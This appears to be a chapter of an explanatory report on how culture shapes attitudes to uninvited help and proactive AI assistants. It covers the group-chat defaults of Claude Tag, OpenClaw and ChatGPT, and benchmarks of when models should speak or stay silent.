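Much of the evidence on uninvited help comes from the United States. Harari and Amir surveyed American workers in their first experiment, the escape-room teams worked in California, and the small groups in *When Should AI Chime In?* came largely from American research and social networks. People elsewhere may react differently. Harari and Amir suggest cross-cultural studies as future work because norms about unsolicited help and feedback vary.

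Culture could affect how people feel about unrequested help, how much initiative they want from AI, and what they consider private. A person's attitude to one of these may not predict their attitude to the others. A woman might be glad when a neighbour carries her shopping in without asking, want software to wait for instructions, and tell nobody outside her family what she earns.

### Helping a stranger in Japan and the United States

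In the 2018 World Giving Index, 72 per cent of Americans said they had helped a stranger in the past month, while Japan ranked 142nd out of 144 countries. Niiya, Handron and Markus (2022), in *Will This Help Be Helpful?*, tried to explain the difference using two models of when to help someone. Under the *golden rule*, a helper asks what she would want in the other person's place, and whether she is able and willing to provide it. Under the *platinum rule*, she asks what this particular person wants in this situation. If she can't tell, helping may embarrass him or make him feel indebted. Niiya and colleagues argue that the golden rule is more influential in the United States and the platinum rule in Japan, where doing nothing can be the considerate choice.

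Four online studies tested this. In the first, 86 Americans and 96 Japanese imagined walking past somebody who had tripped, and explained why they hadn't stopped. For 37 per cent of the Japanese but only 19 per cent of the Americans, the first reason was about the stranger's needs, for example that help might have been unwelcome. The Americans were more likely to mention something about themselves, such as being lazy or having a bad day.

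The second study varied how certain it was that someone needed help. In it, 598 Americans and 1,590 Japanese rated how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to give up a train seat to a woman who looked pregnant. When the stated chance that she was pregnant was 10 per cent, the Americans averaged 3.01 and the Japanese 2.49. When it was 100 per cent, the averages were almost the same, at 4.54 and 4.43. In a second scenario, about a person squatting by the road who might be ill, the gap had closed by the time the chance of illness reached 70 per cent. At 100 per cent, the Japanese were slightly more willing to help.

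In the third study, about 400 people in each country read one of three scenarios. When a lost tourist asked for directions, Americans and Japanese were about equally willing to help (4.14 and 4.22). When somebody tripped and said nothing, the Americans averaged 3.95 and the Japanese 3.38. The Japanese also thought the person needed help less, which statistically accounted for about a third of the gap in the two scenarios where nobody asked. They expected help to do less good, but not more harm. In Horvitz's calculation, a lower chance that help is wanted and a smaller benefit from it are both reasons to hold back.

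In the fourth study, 202 Americans and 204 Japanese imagined that they had already helped the stranger. Even when the stranger thanked them, the Japanese were much less inclined than the Americans (by about 1.5 standard deviations) to call what they had done "helping", and less willing to do it again.

The Japanese respondents seem to have wanted better evidence of need before acting. These results don't suggest that they cared less about strangers, since they were just as willing to help once the need was clear. But the studies are about people who give help, and they show little about how it feels to receive it. One of the two questions measuring perceived need did ask how much respondents would want help in the stranger's place, but that is a golden-rule question, so the measure mixes the two models that the research was meant to separate.

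All four studies also used imaginary situations and strangers. Niiya and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty discourages help as much between people who know each other, and members of a group chat usually do.

### How much initiative people want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues surveyed European Americans, African Americans and people in China. The researchers expected people who see themselves as independent of their surroundings to want control over AI, and people who see themselves as part of their surroundings to be more comfortable with AI that influences them. In a pilot study of 373 people, the Chinese participants were the most likely to prefer pictures in which the environment shaped the person.

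In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants each read about an imaginary future AI, such as one that manages a home or analyses team meetings. They then described their ideal version of it. For each characteristic in the last three rows of the table, they had to choose between two options.

| Preference | European American | African American | Chinese |
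|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected with it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| It should have autonomy, not "little autonomy" | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| It should be spontaneous, not mainly do pre-planned tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| It should take part in social situations, not stay in the background | 20% | 35% | 66% |

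The groups differed most on how much initiative and influence the AI should have. They differed much less on control, which the Chinese participants still considered fairly important. The Chinese sample was younger, with more men and higher relative incomes, but the differences in preferences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

The survey didn't measure how people react to being interrupted. A person may like the idea of AI that takes part in social situations and still be annoyed when it comments on her cousin's message. *CompanionSim* (2026) had participants from four countries, including India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Average ratings of the AI differed substantially between countries and were highest in Nigeria, but companion-like behaviour changed the ratings in much the same way everywhere. That study didn't test unprompted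 help either, but it shows that people in one country can like AI more in general without being any more tolerant of a particular behaviour.

The findings of Ge and Niiya need not conflict, because the studies concern different countries and different relationships. They might seem to conflict if we treat China and Japan as a single "East Asian" culture, since one would suggest that people there want more initiative and the other that they want less. But a Japanese commuter who hesitates to help a stranger might be happy for her own software to anticipate what she needs, especially if she doesn't feel she owes it anything in return.

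*Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe, 2024) provides some evidence that expectations of proactive assistants differ between cultures. The researchers asked 64 Americans and 71 Japanese people to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant about the weather, the news and a problem with a friend or colleague. In 26 of the Japanese conversations and only 5 of the American ones, the assistant worked out what to do next without being told. In one Japanese example, a parent says they hope it will be sunny for their child's sports day at the weekend, and the assistant supplies the forecast without being asked. Seaborn and colleagues connect this with *kūki wo yomu*, or "reading the air", which means noticing what people want without making them say it.

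However, the Americans let the assistant take the lead more often, in 67 conversations compared with 51, even though they wrote fewer conversations overall. Most of the examples of unsolicited advice were also American. "Initiative" therefore includes at least noticing an unspoken need and taking charge of the conversation, and people may want different amounts of each. A single setting for how proactive an assistant should be would combine the two.

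The participants wrote these conversations in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a language-model assistant, and the Japanese group was considerably older. The user also spoke first in most examples. A more direct test would be to send the same uninvited messages to similar groups in several countries and record whether people welcomed them or wished the assistant had kept quiet.

### Attentiveness and intrusion at home

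There is only limited evidence that culture affects how people see proactive help, although writers on smart homes sometimes treat this as established. *From Rights to Rites* (Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that people in collectivist settings may see such help as attentiveness or care, while people in more individualistic ones may find it invasive. This is plausible and, if true, would matter a great deal to designers.

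The statement comes from the paper's review of earlier work, which cites three sources for cultural variation in expectations. *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) compares types of device. Its participants rated voice assistants as the least secure and the least protective of privacy, but all 401 were in the United States, so the survey can't show how Americans differ from people elsewhere. The other two sources, a 2001 paper on the challenges of home computing and a 2011 study of household routines, appeared before smart speakers were on sale, so they can't show how people in different cultures react to one that speaks unprompted.

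For their own research, Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly in India and the United Kingdom. They did not interview households. The interviews are good evidence of how developers think about intrusion. One developer said that an assistant had gradually started "feeling pushy" over several releases, although nothing had technically broken. Another had learned not to increase an assistant's autonomy without "letting people say no". But developers hear about households mainly through complaints, usage data and user research, so they may never learn why a family unplugged its speaker.

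The contrast between attentiveness and intrusion is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Even if it holds on average, it could mislead a designer about a particular home. Where relatives often help one another unasked, a daughter-in-law might welcome such help from her husband's mother but hate it from a smart speaker that his mother installed.

### Privacy in public and in the family

Views of privacy also differ between countries, but much depends on who is watching what. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Chinese participants were much more accepting of AI-enhanced surveillance, scoring about 1.0 standard deviation higher than Europeans and about 1.3 higher than Americans. Europeans and Americans preferred conventional surveillance to the AI version.

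Acceptance of road cameras in China is weak evidence that Chinese families mind less than families elsewhere if an assistant reads their messages. Road cameras monitor strangers who could injure one another, whereas people in a family chat confide in relatives they have chosen to tell. Under contextual integrity, these are different information flows with different norms.

A survey of how much privacy people want can also miss whom they want it from. Suppose a man tells his sister he has lost his job. One family may expect her to tell their parents that evening, because the news concerns the whole household, while another would see telling them as a betrayal. Both families might be horrified if the neighbours found out. An assistant could go wrong in the first family by treating the news as the brother's secret, and in the second by mentioning it to his mother. In Petronio's terms, the families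 disagree about who co-owns the news, and a scale from "private" to "open" can't capture that disagreement.

### What language models know about other countries

An assistant might try to solve these problems by using its language model to estimate what different cultures consider appropriate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared such estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in 10 situations. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

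All four models underestimated how much societies differ. Their estimates varied only 43 to 49 per cent as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what is considered vulgar. Talking was among the behaviours they estimated least accurately, which is a concern for software that has to decide when to speak.

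Writing to the models in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. An assistant that hasn't been told where a group lives may therefore follow its model's estimate of American manners.

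The survey is limited because about 70 per cent of its participants were students and its questions covered people's behaviour rather than an assistant's. All four models have successors, which may do better. But even perfect estimates of every national average would not show how well those averages describe the people in a particular chat.

### A national average and five people in a chat

Differences within countries are large. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do, and what they thought was socially appropriate, when a cultural norm conflicted with someone's preference. In one example, an Indian host expects guests to wait before eating, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot.

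The country where a scenario took place was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the norm. But participants agreed least about situations in their own country, perhaps because people know the exceptions there and see other countries in simpler terms. If so, someone who confidently describes how people in a country behave may not know that country very well.

What people considered appropriate also sometimes differed from what they would do. Participants in Brazil and India were somewhat readier to follow their own preferences than they thought was socially acceptable, while those in the United States and South Africa were somewhat less ready to do so. These gaps were modest, but they mean an assistant could identify a norm correctly and still misjudge what a person wants.

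The language models in the study often chose the same answer as most people, but were poor at recognising which situations divided people. The best correlation with human uncertainty was only 0.24. Telling a model a participant's country, age and gender didn't consistently help. The models were also more inclined to enforce cultural norms in scenarios set in South and East Asia than in Western ones. Most of the models were small, but the pattern suggests a real danger that an assistant that learns a family is Indian will give more weight to assumptions about Indian families and less to what this family has said.

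In a survey by Ge and colleagues, 66 per cent of Chinese participants and 20 per cent of European American participants favoured AI taking part in social situations. If we divided each set of participants into groups of five at random, about 87 per cent of the Chinese groups and 67 per cent of the European American groups would include people on both sides of the question. Real friends and relatives probably agree more often than random strangers, but they would have to agree much more often before we could tell from nationality alone whether a group wants AI to take part.

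The same survey also shows why country is a poor basis for an assistant's settings. African Americans were significantly more interested than European Americans in connecting with AI and in giving it influence, so a single setting for Americans would hide that difference. Borah and colleagues themselves call country a coarse proxy for culture, since most countries contain many languages, regions and ethnic groups.

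If a company knows nothing else about its users, a national average may be better than assuming everyone is like its own employees. The company could reasonably use such averages to decide where to test a product or which features to offer. But an assistant in a group chat can find out what that group wants, so guessing from a national average is much harder to justify.

### Asking the group

The best evidence in favour of asking comes from Niiya and colleagues' study involving a lost tourist. Once the tourist had asked for directions, it made no detectable difference whether the person he asked was Japanese or American. If the members of a chat say clearly what they want, an assistant has little need to know which culture they come from.

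People don't always say what they want. Niiya and colleagues describe the Japanese practice of *enryo*, in which people hold back their wishes out of consideration for others, who are expected to guess them. This guessing, called *sasshi*, works when people share enough context, but an assistant that has just joined a chat has very little. If it asks the group, "Does anybody mind if I post reminders?", someone who does mind may say nothing, and the assistant may take the silence as permission.

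People outside Japan may also keep quiet to avoid contradicting a manager or hurting the sister who set up the assistant. Some developers Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed had learned to treat a long silence as a possible sign of discomfort. Silence can also mean someone is happy or busy. As with Team Agent, a lack of complaints is therefore no reason to give an assistant more freedom.

Suppose Aya in Osaka, her brother Ken in Chicago and their cousin Rui in São Paulo are planning their grandmother's ninetieth birthday in a group chat, and Ken adds an assistant. Aya would love some help because she is doing most of the organising, while Ken wants the assistant only to answer questions. An assistant following a rule based on nationality would first have to decide which of the three countries the chat belongs to, and might then wrongly predict that Aya would be the most reluctant to have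 it speak up.

The assistant could begin by staying quiet in the chat and privately asking each of them the same question, with an example of a reminder it might post. They could choose to get such reminders in the chat, privately or not at all. It should ask what each person would like rather than what the family would find acceptable. Otherwise all three might say yes because they assume the others want reminders, and end up with an assistant none of them wanted.

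Even when people answer privately, others in a group this small can work out who said what. If the assistant announces that somebody has refused, Ken will know it was Aya or Rui. It could instead say only that not everyone has chosen reminders in the chat, which would also be true if someone hadn't replied yet. Aya could then get her reminders privately, and nobody would have to refuse in front of the family.

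Research on culture is more useful for deciding how to ask people whether they accept an assistant than for predicting their answer. *Enryo*, the Japanese custom of holding back out of consideration for others, is a good reason to ask in private and make refusal easy, and people who are used to speaking bluntly lose almost nothing from this. Researchers could test this approach by asking some groups publicly and others privately in several countries. If fewer people accept the assistant when asked privately, some of the public acceptances were probably just politeness.

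## The rules that deployed assistants follow

An assistant can ask the members of a chat what they would like, but until they answer, it follows the defaults its maker chose. Anthropic, OpenAI and the OpenClaw project have published rules for assistants in group conversations. These documents are good evidence of what the makers intend, but they don't show how often an assistant speaks at the wrong moment.

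### How Claude Tag handles a message

Claude Tag is the version of Claude that teams add to Slack. When Claude Tag launched in June 2026, Anthropic said customers could enable unprompted updates. According to the current documentation for the beta, "Respond automatically" is the default in channels, so Claude reads messages that don't mention it and may answer them.

Until August 2026, a small classifier decided whether Claude should act based on each new message alone. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an example of what this missed. One engineer posts a theory about a bug, and another posts evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, so the classifier is right to do nothing each time, but anyone who read both messages would see a theory worth checking. Anthropic removed the classifier, and Claude now decides for itself using recent messages in the channel,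 its memory of the channel and any standing instructions.

Suppose a museum has added Claude to its exhibitions channel, and Ingrid writes, "Has anyone heard whether the lender's crates will fit in the lift?" Claude can do one of five things:

- It can do nothing, which is the usual outcome.
- It can offer to find out, either in a one-line reply that everyone sees or in a private suggestion to one person.
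- It can answer in a thread, if it already has the answer and can fit it into one message.
- It can pass the question to a job it is already doing elsewhere, such as planning the delivery, without posting anything in the channel.
- It can start a new job and compare the crates with the lift, but only if somebody in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work without being mentioned.

The last condition is stricter than Anthropic's August example, in which Claude started investigating the bug without being mentioned and brought in both engineers. The stricter rule seems better because people have to check the results of an unwanted investigation, whereas they can read an unwanted answer in seconds. One member can still lift the restriction for everyone, since Claude saves that instruction in the channel's memory and applies it to all members' messages.

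Anthropic grades Claude's choices against a rubric whose principles include how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better placed to respond. Horvitz's calculation doesn't treat this last principle separately. Claude might know the size of the lift, but if Omar deals with the lender, Ingrid would also learn from his answer that he is looking after the crates, and waiting for him lets him keep his part in the work.

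Anthropic reports that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond. In its post, the company doesn't explain what it measured, how many messages it used, who decided which choices were right, or how good the classifier had been. If the classifier was right 70 per cent of the time, Claude could now be right 91 per cent of the time, or it could make 30 per cent fewer mistakes and be right 79 per cent of the time. Anthropic also doesn't separate false alarms from misses. If 95 of every 100 messages call for silence, an assistant that never spoke would be right 95 per cent of the time despite missing every message that needed a reply.

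### Private suggestions and the off switch

A private suggestion appears in a thread as a card that only one person, such as Ingrid, can see, with buttons to accept or decline. If Ingrid declines, Claude posts nothing. If she accepts, Claude starts work and tells everyone in the thread that she accepted, quoting the suggestion in full. This lets colleagues know why Claude is doing the work, but it makes accepting more awkward than declining. Ingrid might be glad to accept an offer to finish the loan form she promised last week, but hesitate when she realises that everyone in the thread will read the offer. Claude could show her the public message before she decides.

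Claude also records whether people in a channel act on its unprompted replies, and sends fewer where they ignore them. This is a sensible way to handle silence because Claude becomes quieter whether a reply annoyed people or they read it and had nothing to add. But the record covers the whole channel, so three people who act on every reply could keep Claude replying often even if twenty colleagues never do.

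Any member can switch a channel to "Only when @-mentioned" by asking Claude or using the channel's settings page, unless an administrator has locked the setting. Claude confirms the change, and the page shows the current choice. Claude still follows threads it has already joined, so members have to silence those one by one. A company that wants the setting everywhere has to change each channel separately.

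An individual has fewer options. Ingrid can mute private suggestions for herself in every channel, but only for a week at a time. To stop them for longer, she has to make a channel mention-only, which also ends unprompted replies there for colleagues who like them.

In most channels, Claude stops reading new messages after more than ten days in which nobody mentions it and it posts nothing, or when enough messages have appeared since it last posted. Anthropic doesn't say how many messages that takes. Claude posts no notice when it stops, and it starts reading again after somebody mentions it and it replies. These pauses probably reduce unnecessary reading, but members can't rely on them for privacy because they don't know when Claude has stopped. Removing Claude from a channel stops it from reading there, and any member can do this unless the company's Slack administrator has restricted the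 command. In its instructions for making a channel mention-only, Anthropic doesn't say whether that also stops Claude from reading.

### OpenClaw's template

People connect OpenClaw agents to their own messaging accounts, so the owner makes most of the choices that a company's administrator and staff make for Claude Tag. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, an agent by default responds only in groups on an approved list and only when somebody mentions it. Ordinary software enforces both rules, and the owner can change them. If the owner lets the agent speak without a mention, its behavior depends much more on OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of instructions that the model reads and the owner can edit.

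Under the template, the agent should speak in a group when somebody mentions it, asks it something or wants a summary, when it can add clear value or correct important misinformation, or when a joke fits. It should stay silent when people are chatting casually, somebody has already answered, the conversation is going well without it, or its reply would interrupt or say only "yeah" or "nice".

These lists cover many of the mistakes that annoyed people who worked with Team Agent, but they can conflict. The tips for preserving recipe cards would have added clear value for Nina and Daniel but also interrupted them. The template doesn't specify which consideration takes priority in a group. During regular checks of its owner's email and calendar, however, the agent must stay quiet if there are reasons both to speak and to stay silent.

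That rule improves on an earlier version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which listed more than eight hours of silence as a reason to contact the owner and a lack of news as a reason not to. After a quiet day, both would apply, and an agent that followed the first would have had to find something to say, much as Muse may have done. The same rule would suit group chats, with an exception for urgent warnings.

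The earlier template also included the sentence about sharing from the deployed agent's file, which said that access to the owner's things "doesn't mean you share their stuff". It described the agent as a participant in groups, not the owner's voice or proxy. The current version allows the agent to post for its owner on request, but limits it to "the information intended for that audience". This is more useful when the owner asks the agent to send something, because the old sentence didn't explain what the agent could share. But the model now has to work out who was meant to know each fact, which models did poorly in Thornton and colleagues' tests.

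A rule about memory gives firmer protection. The agent should load its long-term memory file only in direct chats with the owner, and it can't repeat in a group what it hasn't loaded. However, the template sets no such limit on the daily notes or on a separate file about the owner's preferences and relationships. These could easily contain something a friend told the owner in confidence.

### Silent but still reading

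An OpenClaw agent that replies only when mentioned still stores the other messages in an approved group as context, unless the owner sets the amount of stored history to zero. The lists of approved people limit who may give the agent a task, but by default they don't limit whose earlier or quoted messages the model receives. A group member may therefore be unable to use the agent even though it can read her messages. On WhatsApp, she may not know it is there, because it works through the owner's account and doesn't appear as a separate member.

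OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* describes an optional mode in which the agent processes every message and may update its memory. It can post only by calling a separate messaging tool, so any reply it writes without calling the tool stays private. A mistake by the agent is therefore more likely to withhold a useful message than to post an unwanted one. Owners need to turn this mode on explicitly. If they only remove the requirement that people mention the agent, it treats ordinary chatter as requests that normally need a reply.

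Requiring an agent to take a deliberate step before posting is a good way to prevent careless interruptions. But the agent still reads just as much, and people in the group may become less aware of it while it stores more information about them.

### ChatGPT in a group of its own

OpenAI approached consent differently by bringing people into a new group chat that included ChatGPT from the start. In *Introducing Claude Tag* and OpenClaw's documents, the assistant joins a conversation that people already have. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November, and the company began extending it worldwide a week later.

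OpenAI wrote that it had taught ChatGPT "when to respond and when to stay quiet", based on the context of the conversation. Group members could mention ChatGPT to get an answer and could give it instructions for each group. It could also react with emoji. Everyone had to accept an invitation, could see who else was there and could leave. ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in the group or create new memories from the conversation.

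These rules would have prevented several problems in the other designs. A friend couldn't add ChatGPT to a chat that had existed for years, and ChatGPT couldn't use what Ruth had told it privately about her father. If somebody started a group from an existing ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI put a copy in the group and kept the private original separate, but the new members could read everything in the copy.

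The drawback was that ChatGPT had little information about the group at first. It had no access to the group's WhatsApp messages, so it couldn't point out that a question had been answered there last month. Some groups might also feel pressure to move to ChatGPT because one organiser prefers it, and members would then have to accept the invitation to stay involved.

OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining ChatGPT group chats on 9 July 2026 and planned to make existing ones read-only. OpenAI said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it was doing this to simplify the product and that it still wants to make ChatGPT more collaborative. Neither announcement contains figures on how well ChatGPT judged when to speak.

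### What the companies' behaviour documents add

Product settings determine when an assistant can speak, but they leave many decisions to the model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to make those decisions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, meant to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

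The new version of the Model Spec has a section on context, which includes earlier conversations, stored memories and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available". The Spec also explicitly requires contextual integrity. In its example, a woman who has told the model she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The same principle would keep Ben's hospital appointment out of an email to his manager.

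The Spec's guidance on initiative distinguishes between helping somebody think and deciding for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Team Agent made a similar mistake with the unfinished poster.

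OpenAI's Model Spec gives some protection to people other than the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the Spec's five values, includes paying attention to the people affected and following social norms. But OpenAI, developers and users direct the model's work, so a person whose messages a user shares with the model seems to depend on it to be considerate. Users can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which has become a user-level principle. Mowshowitz regrets this change but reports an assessment that it makes no practical difference.

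Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. In a family chat, a considerate character might lead an assistant to leave Nina and Daniel alone with their memories even if no rule mentions recipe cards. But a user can't check a model's character as easily as she can check whether it followed a rule.

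KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Rules and virtues in a company document cannot replace settings that people can see. OpenAI's newer always-on agents, called dots, combine instructions with other controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. The user who connects her apps sets these rules, so they protect her correspondents only if she thinks of those people.

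### The defaults compared

| | Claude Tag | OpenClaw | ChatGPT group chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | May reply unprompted in channels where it is active | Replies only to mentions, in approved groups | Judged for itself when to reply |
| Who can change this | Any member, unless an administrator has locked the setting | The owner, in a configuration file | Members could give it instructions for the group |
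| Who is told | Members can check the setting; nobody gets a notice when reading stops | On WhatsApp, no separate account shows members that it is there | Everyone accepted an invitation to a ChatGPT conversation |
| Whether reading stops when speaking does | Removal ends both; unclear for mention-only | No, unless the owner changes the history settings | No, it followed the conversation while silent |
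| What non-members can do | No control of their own; administrators limit where memories can go | No control of their own; the owner decides what the agent may store | No control of their own; ChatGPT kept no memories from the group |

OpenClaw is the quietest by default, but it gives the other people in the group the least control over it. Claude Tag posts more readily and gives members a much better way to turn it off. ChatGPT's presence was the most obvious, since nobody could join a conversation without knowing it was there.

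All three leave non-members dependent on somebody else to protect them. Martin can't stop his children from discussing his eyes in these chats, and it would be unreasonable to let him. But a product could let him ask what an assistant has stored about him and have it deleted. Anthropic protects one group of outsiders in advance. Claude is off in channels that include guests or people from another company unless an administrator turns it on, because these people had no part in the decision to buy it.

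### Opt-in or opt-out

An assistant with an *opt-in* default takes the initiative only after people choose to allow it, while one with an *opt-out* default does so until somebody stops it.

The best argument for opt-out is that people can't ask for help they don't know they need. Neither engineer in Anthropic's example would have mentioned Claude, because neither had noticed that the other had half the answer. People also rarely look for settings, so an opt-in feature may never reach many teams that would like it. In a work channel, an unwanted reply usually does little harm, and any member can switch the replies off after seeing a few.

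One argument for opt-in is that opt-out makes the people who mind the assistant object to it, perhaps in front of a manager who likes it. By then it has already read their messages, and turning it off doesn't undo that. In Claude Tag, Claude becomes active in a channel when somebody mentions it there, so one colleague can start this by asking a single question, perhaps without wanting Claude to keep reading the channel.

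People often leave settings they dislike unchanged, so a company that finds most channels still using its default has learned very little about whether people like it. Suppose a channel has ten members, six who like unprompted replies and four who dislike them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of changing an unwelcome setting in the first month. If the replies are on by default, there is a 66 per cent chance that none of the four turns them off. If they are off by default, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of the six turns them on.

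The choice between opt-in and opt-out should depend on which mistake is worse. In a family chat, months of unwanted reading by the assistant are worse than a few missed suggestions, so opt-in is clearly better, and everyone in the chat should have to agree. Opt-out is easier to defend in a large project channel, where people post mainly about shared work and expect many colleagues to read it.

Smaller teams could use a trial that ends by default. Claude could reply unprompted for two weeks, then go back to replying only when mentioned, unless members said privately that they wanted the trial to continue.

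## Tests of when models speak and when they stay silent

Anthropic hasn't published the test behind its claim that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond. Academic researchers, however, published several tests of this kind in the second half of 2026. Overall accuracy is a poor measure in these tests too, because a model that never speaks can score very well.

The dataset behind *Jarvis*, the meeting agent that corrects people aloud, contains 180 invented discussions of research papers, with 50,400 turns (individual contributions). At 2,520 points, the group lacks a fact or gets one wrong and nobody puts it right. Jarvis should speak up at these points and stay silent on the other turns, about 95 per cent of the total.

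Measuring the two kinds of mistake separately is more informative. The *miss rate* is how often an assistant stays silent when it should help. Jarvis missed 9 per cent of 1,800 gaps in the group's knowledge and 23 per cent of 720 false statements. The *false-alarm rate* is how often an assistant speaks when it should stay silent. Jarvis spoke 3 per cent of the time when somebody in the group had already answered the question or corrected the error.

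As with the scam detector, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a lot of unwanted messages. If Jarvis wrongly spoke on 3 per cent of the other turns, it would make about 1,440 unwanted remarks and 2,190 useful ones, so 40 per cent of its remarks would be unwanted. The true share is probably much lower, since most turns are less likely to prompt an unwanted remark than a mistake somebody has just corrected. But people in a meeting notice how many of an assistant's remarks are unwanted, so a good test should report that share as well as the two rates. Fu and colleagues' 23 per cent for PRISM was a share of this kind.

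### Asking the people who were there

Jarvis's developers knew when it should speak because they had planted the errors. A transcript of a real conversation doesn't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent, so *When Should AI Chime In?* asked the participants. Its benchmark, PITCH, uses 35 typed conversations, each 15 to 25 minutes long, among 89 people in groups of two to four. Fourteen groups planned a trip or event, and 21 discussed research, mostly about AI and computing.

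Afterwards, the participants reread their conversation and wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as prices or evidence for a claim. The researchers removed phrases like "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed where a message belonged. For each message, the group's members separately chose the turn it should ideally follow (the *ideal turn*) and an acceptable window, from when the message became relevant to when it stopped being useful. They could also say that it should never appear. They then saw one another's choices and could change their own, but kept the same ideal turn 85 per cent of the time. The process produced 1,091 judgments.

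Members all chose the same ideal turn for only 30 per cent of messages, although 77 per cent of messages had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. The window of acceptable turns was typically six or seven turns long for one person and three for the whole group.

The researchers tested 15 models, in 28 configurations, in three ways:

- In the live test, the model sees one turn at a time and decides whether to post the message now. Its first yes is final.
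- In the delayed test, it can see five turns ahead before deciding.
- In the full-transcript test, it reads the whole conversation and picks one turn.

Suppose Dev, Hana and Lucy spend 50 turns planning a weekend in Boston, and Hana later writes a message listing cheap seafood places. She would put it after turn 22, when Dev asks where they should eat, but would accept anywhere from turn 20 to turn 28. Dev would put it after turn 24 and accept turns 22 to 30. Lucy thinks it would be most useful after turn 41, when they add up the cost of the trip, and would accept turns 40 to 44.

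| The model posts after | Someone's ideal turn? | In someone's window? | Members who accept it | Distance from the nearest ideal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 9 | No | No, too early for everyone | None | 13 turns early |
| Turn 24 | Yes, Dev's | Yes | Two of three | None |
| Turn 35 | No | No, between windows | None | 6 turns early |
| Turn 41 | Yes, Lucy's | Yes | One of three | None |

A model might post the list after turn 9 because Dev has just mentioned lobster. The list is relevant then, but the friends are still choosing dates. If the model posts at turn 41 instead, it gets a full score for matching one friend's ideal turn, even though the other two wouldn't want the message there. The paper also reports how many members accept each placement, which is a better measure for a shared space.

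The next table gives the main results. The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the members' windows overlapped.

| Who placed the message | Matched someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
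| Lay people deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A turn chosen at random | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

When models decided live, 46.4 per cent of their placements came before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0 per cent after every window had closed. The lay people, who had not taken part in the conversations and earned a bonus for landing in a window, were too early 39.7 per cent of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what the group will say next. Results also varied widely between models. The best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal turn for 32.8 per cent of messages, well above the lay people's result, while the worst managed 6.2 per cent.

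Live decisions are also difficult because the model has to decide again at every turn and can't undo a decision to speak. Suppose the window for speaking opens after 20 turns, and the model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each of them. It will be right on 97 per cent of those turns but still post too early in 46 per cent of conversations. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, with many occurring when somebody first mentions the subject.

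The models' written reasoning suggests that they hardly considered waiting. The researchers had another model sort 4,349 justifications for posting. Of these, 92.8 per cent cited only the message's relevance to the current turn, 7.0 per cent cited good timing, and 0.14 per cent, or about six, weighed waiting for a better moment. This omission is serious because waiting can be much more valuable than posting at once, as it was for Priya's question about the glass collection. The instructions may be partly responsible, because the researchers told the model that it had information that could help the group and asked whether to insert it now, without mentioning the downsides of interrupting. A developer could easily test whether adding a sentence about those downsides to the prompt makes models wait more often.

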